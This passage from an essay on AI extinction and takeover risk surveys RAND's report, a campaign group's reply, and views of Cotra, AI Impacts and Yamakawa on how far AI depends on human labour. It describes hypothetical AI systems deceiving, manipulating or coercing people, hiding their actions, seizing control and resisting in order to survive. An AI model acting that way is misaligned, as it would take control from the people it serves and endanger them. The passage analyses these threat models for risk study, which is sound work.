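In 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which reached a related conclusion. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team concluded that killing every human would be immensely hard for an AI system, though not impossible. The system would need the following, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

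- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could do it
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without human support

The last is necessary because some people would survive the initial collapse, so the system would have to keep acting after the workers who maintained it were gone. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

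The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI system could take control long before it could kill everyone. It gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, where 9 million people surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. Once in control, a system could take as long as it needed to do anything else. A reader of the reply objected that RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. The Dutch example also leaves out the German army already in the country. An AI system without robots would need people to do what that army did, although, as the reply suggests, it might hire or deceive them.

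Cotra likewise thinks AI systems might take over the world while still relying on people for essential physical work, and might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing some of them. AI Impacts answers that controlling everyone with the relevant skills worldwide would be much harder than controlling a small group. That answer is fairly strong while AI needs tens of millions of people but would be much weaker if AI needed only a few thousand, which is why Cotra wants somebody to track the number.

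Dependence therefore gives AI a good reason not to kill everyone yet, but much less reason not to take control. Yamakawa suggests that people could bargain with their physical abilities, and might deliberately delay self-sufficient AI to keep that leverage. He warns that an AI system that wanted to survive might resist.

Workers may also have less leverage over an AI system than their numbers suggest. Grid operators, miners and truck drivers mostly serve other people, so the system wouldn't have to persuade them to keep working, and they couldn't strike against it without cutting off supplies to their neighbours. People could more easily withhold work that only AI needs, such as making new accelerators, but the existing accelerators would keep running for years.
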